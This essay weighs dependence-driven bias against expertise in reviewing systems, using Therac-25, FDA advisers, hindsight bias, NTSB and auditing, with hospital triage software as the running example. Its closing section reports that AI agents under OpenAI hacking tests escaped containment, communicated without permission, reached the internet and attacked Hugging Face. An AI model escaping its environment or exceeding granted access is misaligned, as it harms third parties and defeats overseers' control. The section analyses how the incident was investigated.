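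The hospital in Tyler, Texas, also trusted AECL at first. In March 1986 a patient felt a violent shock during treatment, and the machine displayed an error message, "Malfunction 54". AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, could not reproduce the message, and suggested an electrical fault. An outside engineering firm found no such fault. The hospital put the machine back into service, and four days later it overdosed another patient.

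This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and worked with its operator to recreate the error. They found that the software missed her correction to a treatment setting if she made it before the machine had finished adjusting its magnets. Long practice had made her fast enough to do this. AECL's engineers had typed too slowly to trigger the fault, but they could reproduce it once Hager explained this.

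Ignorance explains AECL's failure in Tyler fairly well, because its engineers did look for the fault but lacked the operator's skill. They also had little reason to suspect the software, because AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors. That exclusion is harder to excuse, since AECL itself had chosen to rely on software where earlier models had hardware safeguards. AECL's letter to Yakima looks more like motivated reasoning or an attempt to avoid liability, because by then the Georgia patient had begun legal action and AECL knew about the Ontario injury. But the employees who wrote the letter may not have known everything their colleagues did, and a company in complete denial would not have redesigned a part after the Ontario accident.

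Hager's hospital needed the machine to treat its patients, but he still found the fault, partly because he could work with someone who used the machine every day. Two injuries in three weeks had also made it very hard to justify believing that nothing was wrong, and Kunda described this need for justification as a limit on bias.

### What can disasters show about bias?

These three cases are famous because they ended badly. If AECL's reassurance had been correct, hardly anyone would remember it. To see how much this matters, suppose 1,000 organisations each receive a warning about a system they depend on, and 100 of the systems are dangerous. Their own staff correctly clear all 900 safe systems and identify 90 of the dangerous ones. The ten they miss all end in disaster.

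Suppose insiders review 1,000 systems they rely on and judge 990 correctly, but wrongly declare ten safe that later cause disasters. A historian who studies only the disasters will find that insiders gave false reassurance every time. She also can't tell whether dependence caused the ten mistakes. If non-users would have missed ten as well, dependence made no difference. If they would have missed only two, dependence or something associated with it explains the other eight. But if the non-users would also have condemned 200 of the safe systems, replacing the insiders might do more harm than good.

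Organisations usually depend on the systems they run, so dependence is also present in nearly every case, whether the review goes well or badly. Finding it in three disasters therefore reveals little about its effects. Hindsight is another problem, because a reader who knows about the wrongful convictions will see at once which of Fujitsu's thousands of fault records mattered, while the staff had to pick them out from the rest.

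The effects of money and legal liability are hard to separate from motivated reasoning because either can be the motive for it. Someone who fears a lawsuit might convince herself that a machine is safe, or she might misreport what she knows, and the surviving records are often consistent with both explanations.

Even so, any one of these cases is enough to show that not everyone who relies on a system underrates its risks. Postmasters, shuttle engineers and a hospital physicist all worked with the systems and recognised dangers that more distant people denied. The cases also show that an organisation can give false reassurance for years while some of its own people, or its supplier's, have good evidence of a fault.

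To find out how often dependence leads to false reassurance, researchers would need a complete set of warnings, including false alarms. A health service could take every serious fault report its hospitals received in one year and have each one assessed separately by staff who rely on the system in question and by equally well-informed people who don't use it. Once engineers had established the cause, researchers could check both assessments against it. Independent accident boards that also investigate near misses may already have some suitable files.

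## Do outsiders judge a system better than its users?

If a hospital keeps its nurses off a review of its triage software because they depend on it, it loses the people who know the software best. Whether outsiders would judge the software better depends on how biased the nurses are and how much the outsiders don't know. Researchers have studied this trade-off in medical science, where the best-informed judges often have a stake in the result.

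### Grant reviewers and their own fields

The US National Institutes of Health awards research grants on the advice of committees of working scientists. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, asked how well committee members judge applications close to their own work. A reviewer may favour such an application because it would bring money and attention to her field, but she can also tell more easily whether the research is good.

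Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them. She treated a reviewer and an applicant as related if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Scientists cite good work more often, so related applicants might do better on merit alone. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. Permanent reviewers serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones. Two applicants with one related reviewer each should be about equally good, but the one whose reviewer is permanent has a more powerful supporter.

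Li measured quality by counting citations to papers on the proposed research. She could do this for rejected applications too, because applicants had often nearly finished the work when they applied, and published it anyway.

In a 2013 draft of the paper, Li reported that each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of a grant by 3.1%, as much as if the application had been a quarter of a standard deviation better. But quality predicted funding over 50% more strongly when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding closely related reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, despite those reviewers' bias.

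The advantage is small, and Li concludes only that expertise "weakly" outweighs bias. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since scientists in a fashionable field may cite one another whatever the merit of the work. Li also warned that favouritism could discourage newcomers from entering a field, an effect her estimate doesn't include. Familiarity doesn't always make reviewers kinder. Gallo (2016) found that grant reviewers with more expertise tended to give harsher evaluations.

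Li's draft includes a mathematical model of when a committee should listen to a biased expert. The committee wants to fund a project only if its expected quality is higher than U, the value of using the money elsewhere. A related reviewer gets an extra personal benefit, B, if the project goes ahead, so he recommends it when

expected quality > U − B

If B is small, he still turns down poor projects, so his recommendation is useful. If B is too large, he recommends so many projects that the committee does better to ignore him, however much he knows. Similarly, a nurse who would want to keep the software unless it was disastrous tells the hospital's board very little by recommending it. But if she recommended withdrawing it, the board should take her very seriously.

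### Drug advisers with financial ties

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve particular drugs, and some of these experts have financial ties to drug companies. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 meetings of these committees held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting adviser declared a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings.

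They then recounted votes on specific drugs without the advisers who had conflicts of interest. At the 43 meetings where this was possible, the margin moved against the drug in 31 cases, moved in its favour in 8 and stayed the same in 4. The recount didn't reverse any results. At a well-known meeting in 2005, outside the study period, advisers who had received consulting fees from the makers of three painkillers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the paid consultants, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. People remember that meeting because it was extreme, so the four-year record is a better guide to how often excluding conflicted advisers would change a result.

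Lurie and colleagues also found that advisers with ties to a competitor of the drug's manufacturer were about 20% more likely than those without such ties to vote for the drug. Money can't easily explain this, since approval could cost the competitor sales. One possible reason is that people who work with any drug company tend to think well of the industry in general. Similarly, a nurse from a hospital that uses rival triage software might have nothing to lose from the review but still share the ward's goodwill towards AI triage.

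*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers far more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers over 15 years. Advisers with ties only to the drug's sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the sponsor's favour that advisers with no ties had. Those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds. If an adviser without ties had a 60% chance of voting for a drug, these ratios would imply a chance of about 69% for an adviser with ties only to the sponsor and 88% for a member of its advisory board.

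Advisers with ties to the sponsor and its competitors did not differ detectably from those with none (1.16 times the odds), but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a similar effect. Companies may also choose consultants who already like their drugs, so these figures don't prove that payment changed anyone's vote. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence that advisers' conflicts affect their votes.

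A recount shows what would happen if the excluded advisers' seats stayed empty, but in practice someone has to fill them. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) studied an act of Congress that effectively excluded advisers with conflicts. Afterwards, committee members' average expertise fell sharply, and Cooper and Golec found that members voted for approval more often. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the excluded advisers had been biased towards the companies. Less expert members may be slower to see the weaknesses in a company's case, but other things could also have changed around the same time, including the quality of the drugs.

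The FDA had reason to expect a loss of expertise from excluding advisers with conflicts of interest. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), a report for the agency, scored 124 advisers on their experience and publications. Those whom the FDA had allowed to serve despite a conflict averaged 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the rest. The consultants also looked for replacements for 17 of the conflicted advisers and found 70 people with enough expertise. Many of these people had conflicts too, and the consultants called the prospect of a conflict-free committee "speculative". Lurie and colleagues were more hopeful, because 7 of the 16 committees they studied had already kept their conflict rates to 20% or less.

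The hospital should find it easier than the FDA to replace its reviewers because it can ask triage nurses from other hospitals, though it would still have to check that they are independent. The FDA appoints patient and consumer representatives to its committees to speak for the public. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) found that 38% of meetings from 2013 to 2022 included a representative active in an advocacy group with drug-company funding. They did not test whether these ties influenced any votes.

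### What an outsider can't see in the file

Even a capable outsider may not know how people on the ward really use the software. Suppose the manual tells the nurses to recheck every waiting patient every half hour. If 20 patients are waiting and each check takes three minutes, one nurse needs an hour to check them all, so she rechecks only the patients who look unwell. An outsider who compares the manual with the log will see that she missed several checks on the man with the blood infection, and may blame her. A colleague would know that nobody has been able to follow the rule since the hospital cut the triage posts. Safety researchers call this the difference between work as imagined and work as done.

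Workarounds, the unofficial steps people take to cope with a system's faults, are harder still to spot. Perhaps the software gives too little weight to confusion in elderly patients, and the nurses have learned to enter "possible stroke" to move these patients up the queue. An outsider might treat the entries as mistakes, or miss them and conclude from how quickly confused patients are treated that the software handles them well. The software would be far more dangerous on a ward whose nurses didn't know the workaround, so a lack of practical knowledge can also make an outsider underrate the risk. Practical knowledge mattered in the Therac-25 case too, where recreating the fault required the machine's operator.

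Users also overlook some problems because they have grown used to them. A nurse who has entered "possible stroke" many times may no longer think of it as a workaround for a fault, much as shuttle engineers came to accept damaged O-rings. An outsider is more likely to ask why she enters it.

A reviewer also can't easily tell from the file why the nurse's decision made sense at the time. The man may have walked in and chatted normally while three other patients had chest pain. To judge her fairly, the reviewer has to imagine not knowing that he would end up in intensive care, and people are bad at this.

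### How knowing the outcome distorts a review

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the problem in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes. One described a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the description. Others also read that one of the four outcomes had happened, which was often untrue. All of them then used the description to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

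In one group of students, those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who thought the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Their beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who thought the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution from their defeats.

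Learning an outcome can be a good reason to revise an estimate, since a British victory is some evidence that the British were strong. Fischhoff therefore asked another group to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who didn't know it. When he asked people to predict the answers of students who had not learned the outcome, the difference was 8.7 points. A reviewer who promises to ignore the patient's infection may therefore still believe that any competent nurse would have foreseen it.

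FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 paper. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but two smaller attempts by other researchers failed. The evidence for hindsight bias extends beyond this paper, though. Roese and Vohs note in *Hindsight Bias* (2012) that the bias has featured in more than 800 scholarly papers, including work on medical diagnosis.

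Hindsight also affects the people who were there. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Weeks or months later, when people thought an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. The triage nurse may likewise remember being more worried about the man than she was. If so, her account will make both the software and her look worse, because she will recall having doubts that the software overrode.

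Reviewers also tend to judge a decision by its result, which psychologists call outcome bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists didn't know the purpose of the study. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

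In a real file, a severe injury might hint at mistakes that nobody wrote down, so some suspicion could be reasonable. But a shift of about 30 points is large, and the reviewers' expertise evidently didn't prevent it. For the hospital, the lenient ratings are as worrying as the harsh ones. If the software ranks ten feverish patients as non-urgent and nine recover in the waiting room, reviewers may call its ranking acceptable nine times and dangerous once, although it made the same mistake every time.

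Nurses who depend on the software would be open to the same errors, but after a serious injury their wish to keep it would counteract their shock. A non-user has no such wish, so she may overrate the danger after a disaster, even if her other judgements are fair.

Some non-users start with a worse opinion of the software. A nurse may have moved to another hospital because she distrusted it, or her employer may have tested and rejected it. Others may have developed algorithm aversion after seeing it fail. These reviewers don't depend on the software, but they aren't neutral. The hospital would do better to look for nurses who never had a say in whether they used it, for example because their employer bought another product before this one came on the market.

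### When does a group of non-users do better?

A little statistics shows how knowledge and bias trade off. Suppose reviewers rate the software's risk from 0 to 100 and the right answer is 50. Users of the software underrate the risk by 10 points on average, which is their bias. Because they know the software well, their ratings differ little from one another, with a standard deviation of 5. Non-users are right on average but have to guess more, so their standard deviation is 15. These numbers are invented. A common measure of accuracy is the expected squared error, where lower is better:

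expected squared error = bias² + variance

The variance is the standard deviation squared, and it represents the random scatter, or noise, in the ratings.

one user: 10² + 5² = 125

one non-user: 0² + 15² = 225

A hospital that can use only one reviewer should choose the user, despite her bias. The answer changes if the hospital averages the ratings of several independent reviewers. Averaging divides the variance by the number of reviewers, because one person's overestimate partly cancels another's underestimate, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the users share.

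four users: 10² + 25 ÷ 4 = 106

four non-users: 0² + 225 ÷ 4 = 56

A thousand users would still score just over 100. With two reviewers, the hospital would do better with one user and one non-user than with two of either kind. The mixed pair's average has a bias of 5 points and a variance of (25 + 225) ÷ 4 = 62.5, so it scores 5² + 62.5, or about 88. Two users or two non-users would score 112.5. The table shows every possible mixture of four reviewers.

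| Users | Non-users | Bias of the average | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10 points | 106 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.5 points | 75 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 points | 56 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 points | 50 |
| 0 | 4 | None | 56 |

With these numbers, the best panel has one user on it. She adds a little bias, but her steadier judgement more than makes up for it.

These results assume that non-users have no bias in common, which is doubtful because of hindsight and distrust. If all four non-users overrated the risk by 10 points, their score would rise from 56 to 156, which is worse than the score for four users. The non-users do better than four users only while their shared bias is below about 7 points. For a mixed pair, the direction of bias also matters. If the user underrates the risk by 10 points and the non-user overrates it by 10, their biases cancel out and the pair scores about 63. If a persuasive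 sales presentation has led the non-user to underrate the risk by 10 points too, the pair scores about 163, worse than two users or one user alone.

The reviewers' random errors also have to be independent. Four non-users who all read the same misleading summary will tend to make the same mistake. If half of each reviewer's variance came from a shared source, the non-users would score about 141 and the users 116, so the users would again do better. Reviewers who talk before they write down their ratings could cause the same problem by copying one another.

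The measure treats overrating a danger as no worse than underrating it. A hospital might reasonably care more about underrating, because that can leave a dangerous tool in use, and this would count against the users. But if the hospital knew that its users underrated the risk by exactly 10 points, it could add 10 to their ratings, and one user would then score 25, far better than four non-users. Nobody is likely to know the figure that precisely, and the nurses can't supply it if they misjudge their own bias as badly as the advisers did in the company-valuation experiments.

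Averaging suits a risk rating, but an incident review also has to find out what happened, and one person who knows the crucial fact can change everyone's mind. Suppose each non-user has a 10% chance of discovering the "possible stroke" workaround and a nurse from the ward has a 50% chance of recognising its importance. If they work independently, there is a 34% chance that at least one of four non-users finds it. Replacing one of them with the nurse raises the chance to 64%. But the nurse may keep the workaround to herself if she fears losing the software.

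## How do other fields protect investigations from bias?

The people who know a crashed aircraft best usually work for the company that built it or the airline that flew it, so air accident investigators have long asked them for the facts and had someone else decide what those facts mean. A hospital reviewing its triage software could do the same with the nurse who enters "possible stroke" to get confused patients seen sooner. She knows something the review needs, but she may also want it to clear the software.

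### Who supplies the facts and who draws the conclusions

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. Investigators work only to prevent further accidents, and leave blame and liability to others. Every country must have an investigation authority that is independent of anyone who could interfere, including its aviation regulator, which may have approved a faulty aircraft. The authority must have unrestricted access to the evidence.

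Companies with a stake in the outcome still take part. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built, registered and operated may each send a representative, who can bring advisers proposed by the manufacturer or the airline. These representatives may join discussions of the causes, and their governments can comment on the draft report. If the investigators don't adopt a country's comments, that country can have them attached to the final report.

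The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keeps companies further from the conclusions. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, it has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it borrows expertise by naming manufacturers, airlines, unions and others as "parties" to an investigation. An NTSB investigator leads each specialist group. All members sign the group's field notes, adding any objections, and later check the factual report for mistakes.

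The parties' role in the investigation then largely ends. NTSB staff analyse the evidence, and the Board's five members decide the probable cause at a public meeting where the parties can't address them. A party may submit its own theory beforehand, but only in writing and on the public record. Everyone who takes part for a party signs NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids withholding relevant information and bars lawyers and anyone representing insurers or claimants from taking part.

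On the ward, the nurse would explain her workaround and check that the reviewers had described it correctly. People who don't use the software would decide whether it was at fault. Her dependence on the software might then distort the verdict less, though it could still affect what she chose to tell the reviewers.

### What can go wrong with the party system

Critics of the party system focus mainly on that gap. Salon (1999) reported that many people saw the Board's reliance on potential defendants for information as its glaring weakness. Defenders replied that the findings are balanced because everyone involved has a conflict of interest. An airline has reason to point out a flaw in the aircraft, and the manufacturer has reason to point out a pilot's mistake. But this works only if the parties want different things. If the hospital and the software company both want to keep the software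 running, neither gains by exposing its faults.

*Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a study by the research organisation RAND, concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances despite its inherent conflicts of interest. It called for experts from universities and government laboratories to become full members of investigations. Six years later, the Board regularly consulted such experts but still gave them only a supporting role, according to *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (Elias, 2006).

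Elias also describes the investigation of American Airlines flight 587, which crashed in New York in 2001. The Board's former chairman said that the airline and the manufacturer, Airbus, had put intense pressure on members over the report's wording. In a split vote, the Board reordered the causes its staff had proposed, giving more weight to the design of the rudder controls and less to the airline's pilot training. Two members objected. The former chairman maintained that lobbying had delayed investigations but never changed a result. The vote doesn't show whether he was right, because the new order also matched the Board's latest safety recommendations.

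Withheld facts are a more serious problem. In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and three days later officials deliberately burned the vinyl chloride in five tank cars because they feared an explosion. *NTSB chair says Norfolk Southern tried to interfere with derailment probe* (Funk, Krisher and Orsagos, 2024) reported that the Board's chair accused the railroad of repeatedly delaying information or failing to provide it. One of the railroad's contractors had denied keeping records of the cars' temperatures, and investigators waited about two months for an employee's messages showing that it had kept them. Norfolk Southern said that it had cooperated fully.

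The temperatures mattered because the cars had been cooling. An investigator said that the railroad and its contractors kept insisting on the burn when the evidence should have made them reconsider. They may have sincerely believed it was necessary, but because their role was separate from the Board's, their belief didn't decide the finding, and the Board judged the decision flawed.

The Board can punish a party that breaks the rules, but doing so can weaken its own investigation, because even investigators who don't depend on a system can depend on the people who understand it. In 2014 the Board expelled the cargo airline UPS and its pilots' union from a crash investigation for publishing their own analysis, according to the workplace-safety magazine ISHN (2014). In 2024 a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details about a door plug that had blown out of an airliner. The Board cut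 off Boeing's access to investigative information but let it remain a party, according to NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). The Board can't impose fines, and ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* suggested that it may have kept Boeing on because it needed the expertise of Boeing's employees.

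When NTSB revised its rules in 2017, lawyers who sue manufacturers complained that a company could hand over evidence as "voluntary" safety information and then use the legal protection for such information to keep it out of court. The Board said the question deserved more thought and promised separate guidance.

The Board also relies on others to collect evidence. Featherston and Sterman found in *Fly By* that from 2015 to 2023, Board staff did not travel to at least 21.8% of fatal air crashes in an average year, although the pandemic year of 2020 raises that figure considerably. In those cases, the federal aviation regulator or someone else did the work at the scene. A Board official replied, "We do not delegate the investigation." Even so, the regulator's inspectors may gather the facts about an accident in which the regulator's own oversight is in question.

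Sometimes the country in charge of an investigation has a conflict of interest, for example if its own forces may have shot the aircraft down. In March 2026 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency responsible for Annex 13, approved guidance suggesting that the country in such cases hand the investigation to another state or invite outside observers. The changes apply from November 2028, but these steps are optional, so a government with something to hide could decline them.

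### Changing the auditor

Financial auditors judge the accounts of the companies that pay them, so lawmakers have tried to limit how close the two can become. American auditors may not own shares in a company they audit, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stopped them from also keeping its books. The United States and the European Union both require auditors of listed companies to rotate, and to observe a cooling-off period before taking certain senior jobs at a client.

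| Rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner must hand over after | 5 years | 7 years |
| Partner may return after | 5 years | 3 years |
| Company must change audit firm after | No limit | Usually 10 years, longer in some cases |
| Wait before a lead partner takes a senior job at the client | 1 year | 2 years |

A new auditor has no past judgements to defend, but she knows less about the company. The evidence on changing audit partners is fairly encouraging. In 2014, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied audits in China, where they could see the corrections that auditors demanded before companies published their accounts. Auditors demanded more corrections in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The departing partners presumably worked harder because someone was about to look at their files.

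The evidence for changing the whole audit firm is less encouraging. Italy has required it since the 1970s. Mara Cameran and colleagues reported in 2015 that newly appointed firms there spent about 17% more hours on the first audit, yet the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. In the United States, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more common in an auditor's first three years with a client, and no more common after a long relationship. But most of those companies had changed auditors by choice, and a company planning fraud might well have replaced an auditor who knew it too well.

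In a laboratory experiment by Nicholas Dopuch, Ronald King and Rachel Schwartz (2001), people playing auditors were less willing to slant their reports towards management when they had to rotate. But auditors in a simple game have little specialised knowledge to lose by rotating, so the experiment captures the benefit of rotation better than the drawback.

Neither kind of rotation changes who pays the auditor. In the Gujarat pollution trial, the regulator also stopped the plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. Rotation would do even less to reduce a ward nurse's dependence on the software she reviews. If a different nurse reviewed it each year, she would have no earlier verdicts to protect, but she would still need the software on her next shift. A cooling-off period might work better, since a nurse who moved to another hospital a year ago may remember the workarounds and no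 longer need the software. The hospital would have to ask why she left, in case her reasons could bias her review.

### An outside investigator for hospitals

England has tried to bring the aviation model into healthcare. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which took its present legal form in October 2023, can enter hospitals and demand documents, and it does not assign blame. Its predecessor's first chief investigator had run the UK's air accident investigations.

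The law also restricts who else can see what staff tell the investigators, with exceptions such as a court order. This "safe space" is meant for people like the nurse with the workaround, who might say nothing if her manager or a patient's lawyer could read her account. Although it protects her from blame, she could still lose the software if the investigators find it dangerous.

The body carries out a small number of national investigations, so hospitals still review most incidents themselves. In maternity care, however, its predecessor's investigations of certain deaths and severe brain injuries replaced the hospital's own from 2018. In July 2025 the government announced plans to move the body into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and regulates hospitals. This is hard to reconcile with the principle behind Annex 13, because an investigator might then have to ask why the commission's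 own inspectors had missed a problem.

### Controlling what reviewers see first

A hospital that can't replace its reviewers can change the order in which they see the evidence. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that examiners had started to see details in the blurred Madrid print after studying Mayfield's clear one.

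Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking in 2008 to keep a suspect's DNA profile from biasing how an analyst reads the evidence. The analyst examines the sample from the crime scene and writes down what it shows before seeing the suspect's profile. In a later version for other forensic work, analysts may change their first reading, but they have to keep the original and record why they changed it.

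Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian showed in 2011 how much such information might matter. They gave 17 DNA analysts the data from a real rape case without telling them about the case. The two original analysts, who knew that another man had accused the suspect, had concluded that the suspect could have contributed to the sample. Only one of the 17 agreed, while twelve excluded him and four found the evidence inconclusive. The 17 also disagreed among themselves, so some of the difference from the original conclusion may come from laboratories' own methods. The study also didn't test whether sequential unmasking solves the problem.

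Reviewers of the infection case could start with a file containing only what the nurse knew when the man walked in, mixed in with the files of ten patients who recovered. They would write down how urgent they would have ranked each patient, then see the software's rankings, and learn the outcomes last. Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore an outcome once they knew it, so hiding it should work better than telling reviewers to disregard it. The procedure might also reduce automation bias, because reviewers would record their own rankings before seeing the software's.

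It would not help a nurse who was on duty that night and already knows how the case ended. It also would not supply facts missing from the file, and whoever prepares the file could leave out something inconvenient.

### Making reviewers explain themselves

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability, the expectation that one will have to justify one's judgements to others. They concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically only under certain conditions. People must know in advance that they will have to justify their judgements, and their audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how the judgements were reached. The most important condition for the ward is that people don't know what the audience thinks.

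In 1983, Tetlock asked people for their views on matters such as capital punishment. Those who expected to explain themselves to someone whose opinions they didn't know considered more sides of the question, while those who knew the listener was liberal or conservative mostly just shifted their stated views toward the listener's. People who can't tell what will please their audience have to prepare for objections from several sides.

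Accountability can also make people check machines more carefully. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students missed fewer events that the automated aid had failed to flag, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, did not help in the same way.

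A nurse who reports to the manager who bought the software knows what the manager hopes to hear. The hospital could instead have her explain her reasoning to clinicians from elsewhere who haven't given an opinion. It should tell her this before she opens the file, because people who have already committed to a view tend to respond to accountability by defending it. Having to explain her reasoning also won't give her information she lacks, and in some experiments accountability made people pay more attention to irrelevant details.

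### Considering the opposite

Asking people to be fair seems to achieve little. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed this in 1984 with students who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty. The students read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. People in this kind of experiment usually find the study they agree with more convincing, and end up with more extreme views than they started with.

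The researchers told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. These students were as biased as those who had received no such instructions. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if the same methods had produced the opposite result. The bias disappeared in that group. The students evidently wanted to be fair but hadn't noticed that they were applying different standards, and the question helped them notice.

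The nurse could ask herself whether she would find the incident report as unconvincing if the same investigation, with the same gaps, had cleared the software. Asking this takes almost no effort, and it resembles the list of weaknesses that made the students in the motorcycle case less biased.

The technique has limits. When Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) had people list ten ways an event could have turned out differently, hindsight bias increased, apparently because ten were so hard to think of that the real outcome seemed inevitable. Listing two did not have this effect. The question also doesn't help with errors the nurse never saw, and a reviewer who privately thinks the software is dangerous can answer it honestly in her head and still write a favourable report.

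### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

All these methods leave reviewers to decide which results are unacceptable, and they usually decide after seeing the evidence. The hospital could decide this before installing the software, while it can still manage without it.

Suppose a hospital can accept its software ranking 2% of patients dangerously low. Every quarter, outside clinicians will re-examine 500 randomly chosen cases, and the hospital will suspend the software if they find 17 or more such errors. If the true rate is 2%, they should find about 10 errors, with about a 3% chance of finding 17 or more. If the true rate is 4%, that chance rises to about 78%. A lower threshold would catch more bad software but also suspend more good software. The hospital can weigh that tradeoff more calmly before anyone has a stake in the result.

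Without a threshold, ward staff who learned of 18 errors could decide that triage is always difficult and that 18 in 500 isn't many. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tested ways of preventing escalation of commitment, using a decision about a company's marketing budget. Setting a minimum result in advance, below which the policy would change, made people less inclined to keep funding a failing choice. So did judging them on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

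Medical researchers have more experience of deciding in advance how they will judge their results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of 25 published later, after researchers had to register that measure in advance, only 2 did. Ordinary treatment had also improved, which made it harder for new treatments to do better, so registration may not explain the whole fall.

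Only the errors that someone finds count towards a threshold, so it would be useless if it relied on a log kept by nurses who rarely check for errors. It can also miss failures of a kind that nobody foresaw. And the people who set it may already want the software badly enough to choose a lenient number.

A threshold also fails if people keep making exceptions to it, as NASA did with the shuttle's eroded O-rings. Someone whose own work doesn't depend on the software should therefore decide whether to grant an exception.

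## Who investigates AI incidents, and what do they depend on?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated the incident and also invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how the agents had behaved. Both teams published on 26 August, so we can compare the company's conclusions about its own systems with those that outsiders drew from some of the same records.

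OpenAI had a lot to lose from a harsh verdict because, although the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype, the company was preparing to release other powerful models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) called the incident a "warning shot" and disclosed that the company had paused some training and was still holding back its largest planned run. These steps went against OpenAI's interests, which is a reason to take its account seriously even though it was judging itself.

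### Two reports on one incident

In its technical report, OpenAI traced events from the first signs in April to its response in July and described the changes it would make. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers narrower questions about what the agents did and why. At 91 pages, it is still longer than OpenAI's 37-page report, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

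| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July |
| Subject | Causes, response and remedies | Seven questions, mainly about the agents' behaviour |
| Access | Its own staff and systems | Six days on site, data that OpenAI supplied, talks with nine researchers |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The three investigators, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |

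OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking evaluation, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found a serious breach of an internal system and took that system offline. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the main attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had announced it publicly.

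OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its shorter summary that they "should have".

The decision of 27 June might have involved motivated reasoning, since stopping the evaluation would have meant losing results the company wanted. But a test of hacking skills is likely to set off security alerts even when nothing is wrong, so an alert during one is weaker evidence of danger than the same alert elsewhere. The staff may also have lacked information. OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July breach didn't know how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen some of it in May.

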